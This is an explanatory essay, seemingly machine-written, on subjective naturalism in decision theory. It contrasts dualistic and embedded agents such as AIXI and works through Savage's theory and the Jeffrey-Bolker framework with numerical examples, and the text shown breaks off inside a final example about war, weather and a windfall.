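# Subjective naturalism about embedded agents, and whether a Jeffrey–Bolker agent can be part of her own world

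## What does it mean for an agent to be part of the world it reasons about?

Decision theory is the formal study of choice. It represents an agent's beliefs and desires and relates them to what she would be rational to do. Subjective naturalism requires a decision theory's model of an agent to contain everything she reasons about, including herself, and nothing she regards as impossible. Herrmann (2023) set out the idea in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, a philosophy dissertation at the University of California, Irvine. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) then used it in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* to compare two established theories. The statistician Leonard Savage's theory, which is still the core decision theory of economics, fails the requirement. The theory developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker comes much closer to meeting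 it.

The requirement is a response to an old habit. Most formal models of choice place the agent outside the world she is choosing in.

### The agent outside the world

The 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence, which Herrmann quotes, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This makes it easy to treat the agent as a function that takes a sequence of percepts and returns an action. A thermostat, for example, is a very simple function from temperature readings to "on" or "off". A rational agent is one whose actions can be expected to score best on some measure of performance, given its percepts and initial knowledge. The definition does not specify what the agent consists of, or whether the environment could ever damage or rewrite it.

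Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call an agent "dualistic" when it is modelled as separate from its environment and connected to it only by fixed input and output channels. Their example is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game through the screen and affects it through the controller, and the game is a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in any of them.

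AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an extreme case of Alexei's situation. It starts with every computable environment, meaning every one whose responses a computer program could generate. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a ten-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a twenty-bit one. As observations and rewards come in, AIXI discards the programs that would have produced different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes this as how such an agent learns which environment it is in. To choose an action, AIXI adds up the rewards along each possible continuation, up to a horizon, and averages these totals over the remaining programs. It assumes that it will also choose the best action at every later step, and takes the action with the highest average.

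AIXI is not computable, because no computer program can carry out that calculation exactly. It considers only computable environments, so none of them contains AIXI itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) agree that AIXI, which Hutter created, is dualistic. They write that the original AIXI assumes its policy is fixed and that nothing in the environment can change it. That assumption is false for a machine running on a chip that someone could unplug.

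### The agent inside it

Demski and Garrabrant's other character is Emmy, an embedded agent: she is part of the environment that she models and acts on. Which action she takes is therefore one more fact about that environment. She has no clean input and output channels. She is smaller than the world she is trying to understand, she can reason about herself and alter herself, and she consists of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant divide the resulting difficulties into four areas:

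- **Decision theory** is the problem of comparing actions when the environment is no longer a function of them and the agent will in fact take only one.
- **Embedded world-models** is the problem of forming good models of a world that is larger than the agent and has the agent in it.
- **Robust delegation** is the problem of building, or growing into, a more intelligent successor that can be relied on to keep serving the original goals.
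- **Subsystem alignment** is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts, including any search processes it starts, from working against it.

Demski and Garrabrant treat the four as aspects of one problem. Subjective naturalism has a much narrower scope, covering questions in decision theory and the part of world-modelling that concerns the agent's picture of herself. It has no bearing on successors or misaligned subsystems. Herrmann acknowledges that he leaves things out, such as an agent that heats up as it thinks and so affects its surroundings through a route that is neither perception nor action.

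### Richness and austerity

The requirement has two parts. The first, richness, is that the model covers everything the agent reasons about, including her own acts, beliefs and deliberation. Suppose a woman deciding whether to buy a year's gym membership wonders about the price, the opening hours and whether she will still be going in March. Her model meets this condition if it also contains the proposition "I go to the gym in March", with some degree of belief attached. It fails if it covers the price and the hours but treats her attendance as something she sets from outside the model, and it then leaves out the doubt on which her decision probably depends. Second, Herrmann requires that she take the same attitudes, belief and desire, towards propositions about herself as towards propositions about anything else.

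Austerity means that the model includes only what the agent regards as possible. The same woman may be quite sure that gym memberships have no effect on the weather. A model in which March may be wet or dry, whether or not she joins, meets this condition. It would violate the condition if it also required her to say how much she would like a membership that *guaranteed* a dry March, because she thinks no such membership can exist. Savage's theory requires agents to rank options of this sort.

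What richness requires depends on which propositions an agent can be credited with, and a commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* illustrated this with a puzzle. Each day for seven days, a woman wakes, picks one of two envelopes, and then forgets her choice. One envelope holds $100. On the first day it is chosen at random, and on every later day the experimenter puts the money in the envelope she did not pick the day before. She has no means of randomising, so the commenter assumes that she picks the same envelope every time and can win only on the first day. The puzzle is whether her model should include a credence that the money is in envelope 1 *today*. If her credence is one half, she will expect $50 a day and $350 in all, but the most she can win is $100. If she thinks either envelope is more likely to hold the money, she will choose it, and on six of the seven days the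 money will be in the other. The commenter concluded that "the money is in envelope 1 today" does not express a proper proposition.

The authors replied that richness does not specify which credences an agent ought to have. If she has a credence, it belongs in the model, once "today" has a precise meaning for her. That seems to be a correct reading of the condition, but it means that richness is only as definite as our account of what she thinks about, and that meeting it does not guarantee that her attitudes are coherent.

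### Whose world?

Both conditions are first-personal. Herrmann's test is whether the agent fits into the world as she believes it to be, so she can pass even if she is wrong about everyday facts or physics. Her model must include gods or magic if she thinks they may be at work, and leave them out if she is certain they don't exist. She need not believe in determinism or hold any particular theory of the laws of nature.

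This makes the requirement deliberately weak. Herrmann works with Bayesian decision theory, which describes reasoning from the agent's own point of view, using her degrees of belief and her values, and treats the truth of those beliefs as a separate matter. He asks whether an agent can think of herself as part of nature and still think of herself as someone who decides. That tension arises within a point of view, so it makes sense to look for it there. But we learn little about what an agent is from the fact that she meets the requirement. A person convinced that she is an immaterial soul could satisfy the two conditions as literally stated, provided that she has beliefs and desires about what the soul does, as she has about everything else.

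Herrmann also distinguishes two projects that are often both called naturalising decision theory. One describes bounded agents, whose reasoning must be computable and must not use more energy than they have. The other describes how an ideal reasoner would think if she regarded herself as part of nature. Herrmann pursues the second, but grants that a full account of how agency arises in the natural world will also need the first.

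Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded World-Models*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against putting the limits off until later. It accepts idealisation in general, since a theory can explain something without being a program that anyone would run, but objects that some idealisations remove what we wanted to understand. AIXI defines rationality only by making the agent far bigger than its world, and an agent inside its world faces several problems that are "different in kind" from the one AIXI solves approximately.

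This objection is strong against AIXI as a model of Emmy, but weaker against Herrmann, who makes a more modest claim. If seeing oneself as part of nature conflicts with seeing oneself as a decision-maker even for a reasoner without limits, taking away her computing power is unlikely to resolve the conflict. His ideal reasoner is also slightly less ideal than the standard one, because the possible worlds in her model are the ones *she* has not ruled out. A mathematical claim she has yet to work out can therefore be true in some of them and false in others.

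### Two ways of being embedded

The phrase "embedded in her own world" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that the agent's picture of the world includes her, so that she has beliefs about her own acts, beliefs and reasoning in the same terms as her beliefs about the weather. Subjective naturalism is about this first sense. The phrase can also mean that such an agent could exist in a world, so that something made of ordinary physical parts could have the beliefs and preferences that the theory gives her.

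An agent can be part of the physical world without having a picture of the world that includes itself, and the reverse is also possible. A thermostat is part of the physical world but has no picture of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that do include themselves in their picture of the world. A dualistic learner has beliefs about environments, but these agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which includes the agent and its surroundings, and they predict their own actions together with what they will perceive. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. But the most general version relies on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about computations, including computations that consult the same device, and that randomise wherever a definite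 answer would produce a paradox. As MIRI points out, agents built on such oracles need unlimited processing power, and no physical machine has that.

One argument seems to count against both kinds of embedding. To model the environment in every detail, an agent would have to model herself in every detail, and that self-model would have to be as big as she is. As MIRI puts it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." This rules out a complete self-model but not richness, which covers only what she reasons about. The woman at the gym can have a view about whether she will go in March without having one about the state of her neurons.

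Including the agent can make a model smaller. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of model. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, a model of the agent predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts the whole stream of actions and observations. In their example, the environment is a single hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, the other holds it fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. A model of the environment needs infinitely many states to track the bit through arbitrarily long runs of holds, because each further reading can shift the odds. But if the agent is a simple controller that never holds more than twice before it resets, the joint model needs only finitely many states.

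The saving makes the joint model less useful to anybody who is trying to choose, because the model covers only what the controller will in fact do and has no information about what a third hold would bring. It is also a model *of* the controller and its surroundings, rather than one the controller has. The example therefore removes one reason for thinking that an agent's picture of the world could not contain her, but it doesn't provide an agent whose picture does.

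### Propositions, credences and desirabilities

Suppose an agent has beliefs about one roll of a six-sided die and nothing else. There are six ways the world might be for her, one for each face. A **proposition** is a set of these ways. For example, "the roll is even" is {2, 4, 6}, and "the roll is above four" is {5, 6}. An **algebra** of propositions is a collection closed under "not", "and" and "or", so one that contains these two propositions also contains "even and above four", which is {6}. Herrmann's reason for closure is that an agent who can consider some propositions can consider their logical combinations. The full algebra here has 2⁶ = 64 propositions, including the necessary one (some face comes up) and the impossible one (the empty set).

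A **credence** is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability P between 0 and 1. If an agent thinks a six-sided die is fair, her credences include P(even) = 1/2 and P(above four) = 1/3. Her conditional credence in B given A is P(A and B)/P(A), so her credence that the roll is above four, given that it is even, is (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

Now suppose she can bet on the roll. If she bets, she wins $4 on an even roll and loses $2 on an odd one; if she passes, nothing happens. Richness requires "I bet" to be a proposition like the others, so there are now twelve ways the world might be. Her credence that she will bet is an **act probability**. Suppose it is 3/4, and that she considers the roll independent of whether she bets.

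The **desirability** of a proposition A is the value to the agent of learning that A is true. Jeffrey and Bolker's formula for it is U(A) = v(A)/P(A), where v is a signed measure, which adds up over separate cases as probability does but can be negative. In the example, v(A) is the sum of payoff times probability over the cases that make up A.

| Proposition A | P(A) | v(A) | U(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
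| She bets | 3/4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| She passes | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| The roll is even | 1/2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| The roll is odd | 1/2 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| She bets and the roll is even | 3/8 | 1.5 | 4 |

The third row depends on her beliefs about her own acts. An even roll is good news only if she has bet, so if her credence that she has bet falls from 3/4 to 1/4, the desirability of an even roll falls from 3 to 1, while the desirability of betting stays at 1. A model that left out her credences about her own acts could not assign a desirability to an even roll.

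The formula divides by P(A), so it assigns no desirability to a proposition with probability zero. Herrmann and colleagues use austerity to keep such propositions out. Their probability function is **strictly positive**, meaning that only the impossible proposition has probability zero. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objected that when there are infinitely many cases, a proposition can have probability zero without being impossible. If a physical constant can take any real value, for example, each exact value may have probability zero even though one of them is the true one. The objection doesn't apply to a die, which has finitely many outcomes. Whether it applies to the full theory depends on Jeffrey and Bolker's algebra, in which every possible proposition can be divided into more specific ones.

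"Decision theory" can refer to a **framework**, which represents an agent's beliefs and values, or to a **decision rule**, which picks an option given those beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues want to keep the two separate. The table is part of the framework, so it doesn't settle what the agent should do. "Take the option with the highest desirability" is a rule, known as evidential decision theory. It favours betting, which has a desirability of 1, over not betting, which has a desirability of 0. Causal decision theory is a different rule, which evaluates an option by what it would bring about. With the die it also favours betting, because betting has no connection with the result of the roll.

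The rules disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Meulemans and colleagues discuss, two identical copies of an AI agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The evidential rule recommends cooperation, because a copy that learns it has cooperated gets the good news that the other has too. The causal rule recommends defection, because it treats the other's choice as unaffected by one's own. Both rules can start from the same credences and values. Jeffrey first presented his framework together with the evidential rule, and many people still treat them as a package, but an objection to the rule is not by itself an objection to the framework.

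## Why does Savage's theory leave the agent outside her own picture?

Savage's theory infers what an agent believes and wants from what she prefers. To make that inference possible, Savage separated the things she chooses from the things she has beliefs about, which leads to the richness failure. He also required her to rank an enormous number of choices, most of which nobody could make, and this leads to the austerity failure.

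### States, consequences and acts

Savage's example is about making an omelette, and Gaifman and Liu (2017) also use it in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a cook comes in to finish the omelette. A sixth egg may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

Savage describes such a problem with three kinds of object. A **state** settles the relevant facts outside the agent's control, here whether the egg is good or rotten. A **consequence** is what she ends up with and cares about. An **act** is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. The table adds illustrative utilities in brackets.

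| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (10) | No omelette, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (6) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted (6) | Five-egg omelette (7) |

The expected utility of an act f is

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s),

where the sum runs over the states s. We take the utility of what the act yields in each state, multiply it by the probability of that state, and add up the results. If the cook's credence that the egg is good is 0.9, the bowl scores 9, the saucer 8.7 and throwing the egg away 6.1. If her credence drops to 0.8, the saucer wins by 8.4 to 8.

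Savage derived these numbers from the cook's ranking of acts, without assuming that she has them in her head. By his representation theorem, if the ranking satisfies his axioms, there is exactly one probability function over states, and one utility function (apart from the choice of zero and unit), such that she prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Herrmann describes this as a way of measuring belief and desire from very idealised behaviour. To find out whether she thinks a good egg is more likely than rain tomorrow, we ask whether she would rather have a prize if the egg is good or the same prize if it rains. We then get numerical probabilities by comparing such events with the outcomes of long runs of coin tosses.

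The most discussed axiom is the **sure-thing principle**. Suppose two acts have the same consequence whenever some event fails to happen. The agent's preference between them should then depend only on their consequences if the event does happen, so replacing the shared consequence with another should not change her preference. For example, if rain would cancel both a hike and a trip to the beach, her preference between them shouldn't depend on whether she would spend the wet day at home or at the cinema.

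### Every function from states to consequences

The theorem requires the agent to rank far more than the three acts in the table. She must rank *every* function from states to consequences, which the philosopher John Broome calls the **rectangular field assumption**. In a table with a column for each state, every possible way of filling in a row is an act. With 10 states and 10 consequences, each of the ten cells in a row can be filled in ten ways, which makes 10¹⁰, or ten billion, acts. The omelette problem has two states and six consequences, so it has 6² = 36 acts, and the cook is considering only three of them.

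One of the other 33 acts produces a six-egg omelette whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. This is a **constant act**, meaning one with the same consequence in every state. Savage needs a constant act for each consequence because he uses these acts to compare consequences. As Gaifman and Liu point out, the cook can perhaps imagine a miracle that makes a good six-egg omelette out of five good eggs and a rotten one, but Savage needs her to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside her real options.

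Describing the consequences more carefully makes the problem worse, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows with a choice between cocoa and lemonade. Savage's axioms require a consequence to be equally good in every state. If lemonade is better on hot days, "I drink lemonade" is too vague, and the consequence has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But every function from states to consequences counts as an act, so some act gives the agent lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold, which is logically impossible.

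### A coin toss that settles whether there is a war

Jeffrey thought that asking for preferences of this kind defeats its own purpose. He was writing about the gambles in Frank Ramsey's earlier theory, but Herrmann applies the objection to Savage, whose theory needs the same sort of object. One example is an act under which there will be a nuclear war if a coin lands heads and peace if it lands tails.

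Suppose the agent thinks that the coin is fair, that the chance of a nuclear war this month is 1 in 10,000, and that the toss has no bearing on whether war occurs. If this act were in effect, heads would lead to war and tails to peace. To believe it was in effect, she would have to raise her credence in war to one half and believe that some mechanism connects the coin to the missiles.

Suppose we want to know whether she thinks heads is more likely than rain. We ask her to compare this act with another, on which there is war if it rains and peace if it stays dry. If she prefers the coin, we infer that she thinks rain is more likely than heads. But to answer seriously, she has to imagine a world in which coins or clouds can start wars, and doing so may change the credences we are trying to measure. For example, someone who wired a coin to a missile silo may also have weighted the coin. Jeffrey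 wrote that an agent who considered such a gamble would have to revise his view of the causes of war and weather so radically "as to make nonsense of whatever judgment he might offer".

Broome (1990) makes the general point in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that setting up a gamble alters causal relations in the world. But the agent's actual beliefs are about a world where those relations are unaltered.

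The theory fails on austerity here because it requires her to say how much she would like a coin to have this power, even though she is certain that no coin does. Herrmann adds that leaving out the upheaval in her beliefs would not help. The model would then fail on richness, because it would omit reasoning that she would have to go through to take the act seriously.

### No credence in her own acts

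The richness failure arises because Savage assigns probabilities to sets of states, and an act isn't a set of states. The cook therefore cannot be 70% confident that she will use the saucer. She has no overall credence that there will be a six-egg omelette either, because that depends on what she does. In the earlier example of a bet on a die, the desirability of an even roll depended on the agent's credence that she had bet. Savage's theory does not allow that credence, although the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn regards its absence as a merit.

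The omission causes trouble even for someone who only wants advice. Suppose a smoker who enjoys smoking and cares how long she will live is deciding whether to quit. If the states are the possible lengths of her life, which would be a natural choice, Savage's formula treats her lifespan as unaffected by smoking, because it uses the same P(s) for every act. It then counts the pleasure of smoking but not any effect on her lifespan. The sure-thing principle also becomes unreasonable when acts affect how likely the states are. The usual remedy, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to choose different states, such as the ways her body might be disposed to respond to smoking.

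But to choose the right states, we have to know which facts the agent considers independent of her own acts. That is one of her beliefs, and a theory that derives her beliefs from her preferences should derive this one too, rather than presuppose it. *Lecture 3*, a set of teaching notes on causal decision theory, adds that Savage's framework has no good way of representing this independence if it is probabilistic. Whether a state is probabilistically independent of an act depends on their joint probability, and the framework assigns no probabilities to acts.

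Herrmann identifies another gap in Savage's theory. Given any list of available acts, the agent picks whichever she ranks highest, but the theory doesn't represent how she comes to believe that those acts are available. This can matter a great deal. For example, a homeowner who discovers that no company will sell her flood insurance has learned something about the risk of flooding. We could include the insurers' decisions among the states, but the model would still leave out the step from "they will sell to me" to "buying is one of my options".

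### What can be said for Savage

According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage firmly held that his theory is valid only in a "small world", and he explained the idea with two proverbs. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world there are some bridges that you can't cross until you come to them. The omelette problem is a small world, so it would be unfair to criticize its two states for leaving out the rest of the cook's life.

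This reply doesn't remove either failure. The small problem she is thinking about includes what she will do with the egg, and she still has no credence about that. The small world also contains all 36 acts, including the miraculous omelette.

Small worlds also hide some of the agent's beliefs. One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome points out that a swimmer may get cramp and drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely the agent thinks these things are. Consequences would have to be detailed enough to leave nothing uncertain, and Broome suggests that complete possible worlds might do. But a complete world already includes a state, so nearly every act would assign some world to a state that contradicts it, as with the hot-weather lemonade on a cold day.

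Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, takes a more relaxed view of small worlds and treats them as frameworks that we construct. For him, an expected-utility analysis is an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's decision in a game of chance, and the comparison may be good or bad. If he is right, the theory isn't meant to describe the agent's own picture of the world, so failing richness and austerity doesn't count against it. But then we can't use it as a model of an agent who thinks of herself as part of her world.

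Another defence treats the strange acts as devices for measuring what the agent believes, so she doesn't have to think that anyone could perform them. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites James Dreier for the view that the nonsensical acts are not such an important problem. If this defence works, it removes the austerity failure, because the acts belong to our instrument and not to her picture of the world. It seems to work when the prizes are modest, since an offer of $10 if a coin lands heads needn't change anything she believes about coins. It fails when the prize is a nuclear war, for Jeffrey's reason. The defence doesn't affect richness, because the instrument measures only her credences about states.

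The number of strange acts the measurement requires therefore matters. Savage used a constant act for every consequence, but Gaifman and Liu proved that two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough to derive probabilities, and also utilities for every consequence that some act could really lead to, as long as each gamble has only finitely many consequences. They argue that a theory of decision needs nothing more. They also drop Savage's requirement that the events include all countably infinite combinations of other events.

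Their agent still has to rank acts made by "cut and paste", which follow one act if an event happens and another if it doesn't. Cutting and pasting the cook's three options gives 3 × 3 = 9 acts, plus whatever the two constant acts add, where Savage required 36. None of the nine makes a good six-egg omelette with a rotten egg, but one makes a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with no saucer to wash in either case. To perform it, the cook would have to know whether the egg was rotten before she broke it.

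The revision can also do without the coin that starts a war. If the states already settle whether there is a war, none of the agent's real options leads to war in a peaceful state, and cutting and pasting them won't produce an act that does. Gaifman and Liu therefore remove much of the austerity failure, but they keep two constant acts, whose prizes must be worth the same to her in every state, including those with a nuclear war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention a result by Richard Bradley that avoids the rectangular field assumption by adding structure to the set of things the agent ranks. Gaifman and Liu don't fix the richness failure, because their acts are still functions, separate from the events that have probabilities.

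A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposed to fix the richness failure by reading Savage's "states" more broadly, since the mathematics doesn't require them to be states of the external world. In the die example, the states could specify whether the agent bets as well as how the die lands. She would then have a credence that she will bet. But acts are still functions defined on all the states, so she would also have to rank passing in a state in which she bets, which makes the austerity failure worse. The sure-thing principle would also be harder to defend, because a state that specifies her act could hardly be independent of it.

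Schwarz reports in *Overlapping acts* that Jeffrey once suggested changing the acts instead. The coin gamble would then be the proposition that if the coin lands heads there is war, and if it lands tails there is peace. This is true if heads comes with war or tails comes with peace, whether or not anything connects them. The agent described above can give it a credence of one half without changing her mind about missiles. James Joyce, a philosopher who works on causal decision theory, replied that an act cannot be a proposition of this kind, because if the coin lands tails, peace alone makes the proposition true. Schwarz finds the objection puzzling. But even if Jeffrey's reading is acceptable, it gives up the causal connection between the coin and the outcome that made the gamble a gamble. Jeffrey also had a broader complaint, which Isaac Levi describes in *Feasibility* as one about "trinitarianism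 where monotheism should do". He thought that acts, states and consequences should all have been propositions from the start.

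## How does the Jeffrey–Bolker theory put acts, beliefs and events in one place?

In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, acts, states and consequences are all propositions in a single algebra. The agent's credences, desirabilities and preferences apply to the propositions in this algebra, which include "It rains tomorrow", "I take the bus" and "I am confident of arriving on time".

Whether a proposition counts as a state or a consequence depends on who is deliberating. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, gives the example of rain, which is a state for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman who performs rain dances. On this view, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will.

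Bradley uses health insurance to show what Savage's separation of the three costs. A given income may be worth more or less to someone depending on her health, and someone with insurance may take less care of herself. As with the lemonade and the smoker, Savage's theory would require her to redescribe her problem until neither dependence remained, and Bradley thinks we can rarely do this. In Jeffrey's theory she can leave both in. If S₁, S₂ and so on are incompatible propositions that cover every case, the desirability of an act A is

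U(A) = Σ U(A and Sᵢ) · P(Sᵢ | A).

The table gives some illustrative numbers.

| Act | Good health | Poor health | Desirability of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy insurance | Credence 0.8, desirability 8 | Credence 0.2, desirability 3 | 7 |
| Don't buy | Credence 0.9, desirability 10 | Credence 0.1, desirability −15 | 7.5 |

Suppose her credence that she will buy is one half. Her overall credence that she will be in good health is then 0.85. If we had used 0.85 in both rows, buying would have scored 7.25 and not buying 6.25, which reverses the order. (Causal decision theorists object to using P(Sᵢ | A) when an act is evidence for a state without affecting it, but here buying does affect her health.)

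The same numbers also give good health itself a desirability of about 9.1 and poor health a desirability of −3. Both depend on her credence that she will buy. Savage's agent has no such credence and, as Herrmann points out, no overall desirability for a state either.

### The algebra

Bolker's theorem doesn't apply to every algebra of propositions. The algebra must be atomless and complete.

An algebra is **atomless** if every possible proposition in it splits into two more specific possible propositions. The algebra for a single roll of a die isn't atomless, because nothing in it is more specific than "the roll is six" except the impossible proposition. To make it atomless, we would have to add "the roll is six and it rains tomorrow", then "the roll is six, it rains tomorrow and the bus is late", and so on without end. Herrmann explains that the theory needs an atomless algebra so that every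 desirability can be an expected desirability, an average over more specific cases. He also thinks philosophers sometimes oversell the point, since one can still recover a utility function on complete possible worlds.

An algebra is **complete** if every set of its propositions, even an infinite one, has a strongest proposition that all its members imply and a weakest proposition that implies all its members. For example, if a complete algebra contains "the coin lands heads within n tosses" for every n, it must also contain the strongest proposition that these all imply, "the coin lands heads at some point".

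Mongin and Baccelli (2020) point out in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* that the two conditions are in tension. The easiest way to get a complete algebra is to count every set of possible worlds as a proposition, but then each single world is an atom. Their example of an algebra that meets both conditions uses propositions about which region of the line from 0 to 1 contains a certain point. Regions count as the same proposition if they differ only by a set of zero length. The proposition that the point lies between 0.4 and 0.6 can be divided forever. "The point is at exactly 0.5" picks out a region of zero length, so it is the same proposition as the impossible one.

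This answers the objection that each exact value of a physical constant may have probability zero without being impossible. In an algebra like this one, the agent can have a credence that the constant lies in any range, however narrow, but there is no separate proposition for each exact value. However, this limits which thoughts the model can include. If she seriously wonders whether the constant is *exactly* 1/137, the model must include that thought, and it can do so only if she gives it positive probability.

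### Ranking everything except the impossible

The agent ranks all the propositions in the algebra except the impossible one. For any two, she prefers one or is indifferent, and her ranking is transitive. Preferring A to B means she would rather learn that A is true than that B is true.

The exclusion of the impossible proposition reflects Bolker's objection, as Herrmann reports it, that we can't reasonably ask someone for preferences about "events or lotteries he feels cannot occur". Bolker's solution is to let the agent choose the states and events herself, since she won't include any that seem impossible to her.

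Her ranking must also satisfy three axioms. The first is **averaging**. Suppose A and B are incompatible. If she prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must also be indifferent between each of them and "A or B". In the earlier bet on a die, an even roll had a desirability of 3 and an odd roll −1.5. "Even or odd" has a desirability of 0.75, halfway between them, because the two are equally likely.

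Mongin and Baccelli describe averaging as a form of dominance, which most decision theorists regard as the least problematic part of the sure-thing principle. They also note that averaging prevents any proposition in the ranking from having probability zero. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B has probability zero. Adding B to A would then make no difference to the average, so "A or B" would be as good as A, but averaging requires it to be worse.

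They call this consequence unpalatable, because events with probability zero matter in game theory and in an agent's decisions over time. For an austere theory it looks more like a merit, since the agent doesn't have to rank what she has ruled out. But what she has ruled out changes as she learns. Once she is certain it is raining, the algebra can no longer include "it is dry". The theorem describes her at a single moment and doesn't cover how one algebra replaces another. It also assigns no desirability to an option she is certain she won't take.

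The second axiom, **continuity**, rules out sudden jumps in her ranking at the limit of an infinite sequence of propositions. Suppose she ranks "the coin lands heads at some point" strictly between two other propositions, B and C. As n grows, "heads within n tosses" approaches "heads at some point". Continuity requires that from some n onwards she also ranks "heads within n tosses" between B and C. A similar condition applies to sequences of increasingly specific propositions. Completeness guarantees that such sequences have limits for her to rank.

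### How preference can test for equal probability

The third axiom, **impartiality**, is the least intuitive. It is based on a test that uses only preferences to determine whether two propositions are equally probable.

Suppose A and B are incompatible and the agent is indifferent between them, so we can give each a desirability of 0. To compare their probabilities, we pick a third proposition C that is incompatible with both and that she prefers to them. Let C have a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.1. If A also has a probability of 0.1, "A or C" has a desirability of 5, because A and C are equally likely. If B has a probability of 0.3, "B or C" has a desirability of only 2.5, because B is three times as likely as C. She therefore prefers "A or C" to "B or C", which reveals that she thinks A is less probable than B. If she were indifferent between the two disjunctions, A and B would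 be equally probable for her.

More generally, if A has desirability u and C has desirability w, then

U(A or C) = u + (w − u) · P(C) / (P(A) + P(C)).

If w differs from u, replacing A with the equally desirable B leaves the desirability of "A or C" unchanged only if P(A) = P(B). This condition doesn't depend on the choice of C, which is why impartiality requires that if she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" for one such C, she is indifferent for all of them.

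It is hard to see why a rational agent should satisfy this axiom unless we already think of her as having probabilities. Herrmann calls it "kind of cheating" and says that Jeffrey made the point himself. Mongin and Baccelli agree that the axiom has no apparent justification apart from its use in the theorem, though they allow that the corresponding axiom in Savage's theory may be no better justified.

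Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, explains exactly what the axiom contributes. He considers the quantity

j(x, A) = x · P(A) − v(A),

which is zero when x is the desirability of A. Without impartiality, we can still represent preferences that satisfy averaging by some function j that adds up over incompatible propositions and increases with x, and the desirability of A is still the x at which j is zero. But j need not be a straight line in x. Its slope plays the part of A's probability, so the weight of A could vary with the level of desirability at which we measured it. Impartiality makes the line straight, which gives A one probability.

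Bolker compares the axiom to the parallel postulate in geometry and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". In an atomless algebra that satisfies the theorem, any proposition splits into two equally probable and equally desirable halves, which can serve as the two sides of a fair coin. This still fits Jeffrey's aim of a theory without gambles, because the halves are propositions the agent already has, so she never has to imagine that a coin controls anything.

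### Bolker's existence theorem

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated and interpreted the main result for Jeffrey's model. Suppose an agent's preferences over a complete, atomless algebra, minus its impossible proposition, satisfy averaging, impartiality and continuity. Then there is a probability function P and a signed measure v such that she ranks A at least as high as B exactly when U(A) ≥ U(B), where

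U(A) = v(A) / P(A).

The die example used her credences and payoffs to calculate desirabilities, whereas the theorem derives both credences and desirabilities from her ranking.

It is easy to check that any ranking of this form satisfies averaging. Both v and P add up over incompatible propositions, so

U(A or B) = (v(A) + v(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)) = (P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

This is an average of U(A) and U(B), weighted by their probabilities. Dividing an act into the states that might accompany it gives the formula for the insurance decision.

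The agent has to rank a great many propositions, but she builds all of them from ones she already has, using "not", "and" and "or". Jeffrey saw this as the main difference from Ramsey's theory, which builds gambles with a causal operation. Jeffrey thought his theory's main virtue was that "it makes no use of the notion of a gamble".

### War or weather, war or windfall

Herrmann adapts an example from Jeffrey to show that doing without gambles makes a practical difference. The example involves three propositions about next week, and for simplicity we will suppose that no two of them can be true together.

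| Proposition | P | U | v = P × U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.001 | −1000 | −1 |
| Fine weather | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A large windfall | 0.000001 | 100 | 0.0001 |

The agent prefers the windfall to fine weather. We might expect her also to prefer "war or windfall" to "war or fine weather", since war is common to both. But the calculation gives

U(war or fine weather) = (−1 + 0.5) / (0.001 + 0.5) ≈ −1

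U(war or windfall) = (−1 + 0.0001) / (0.001 + 0.000001) ≈ −999.

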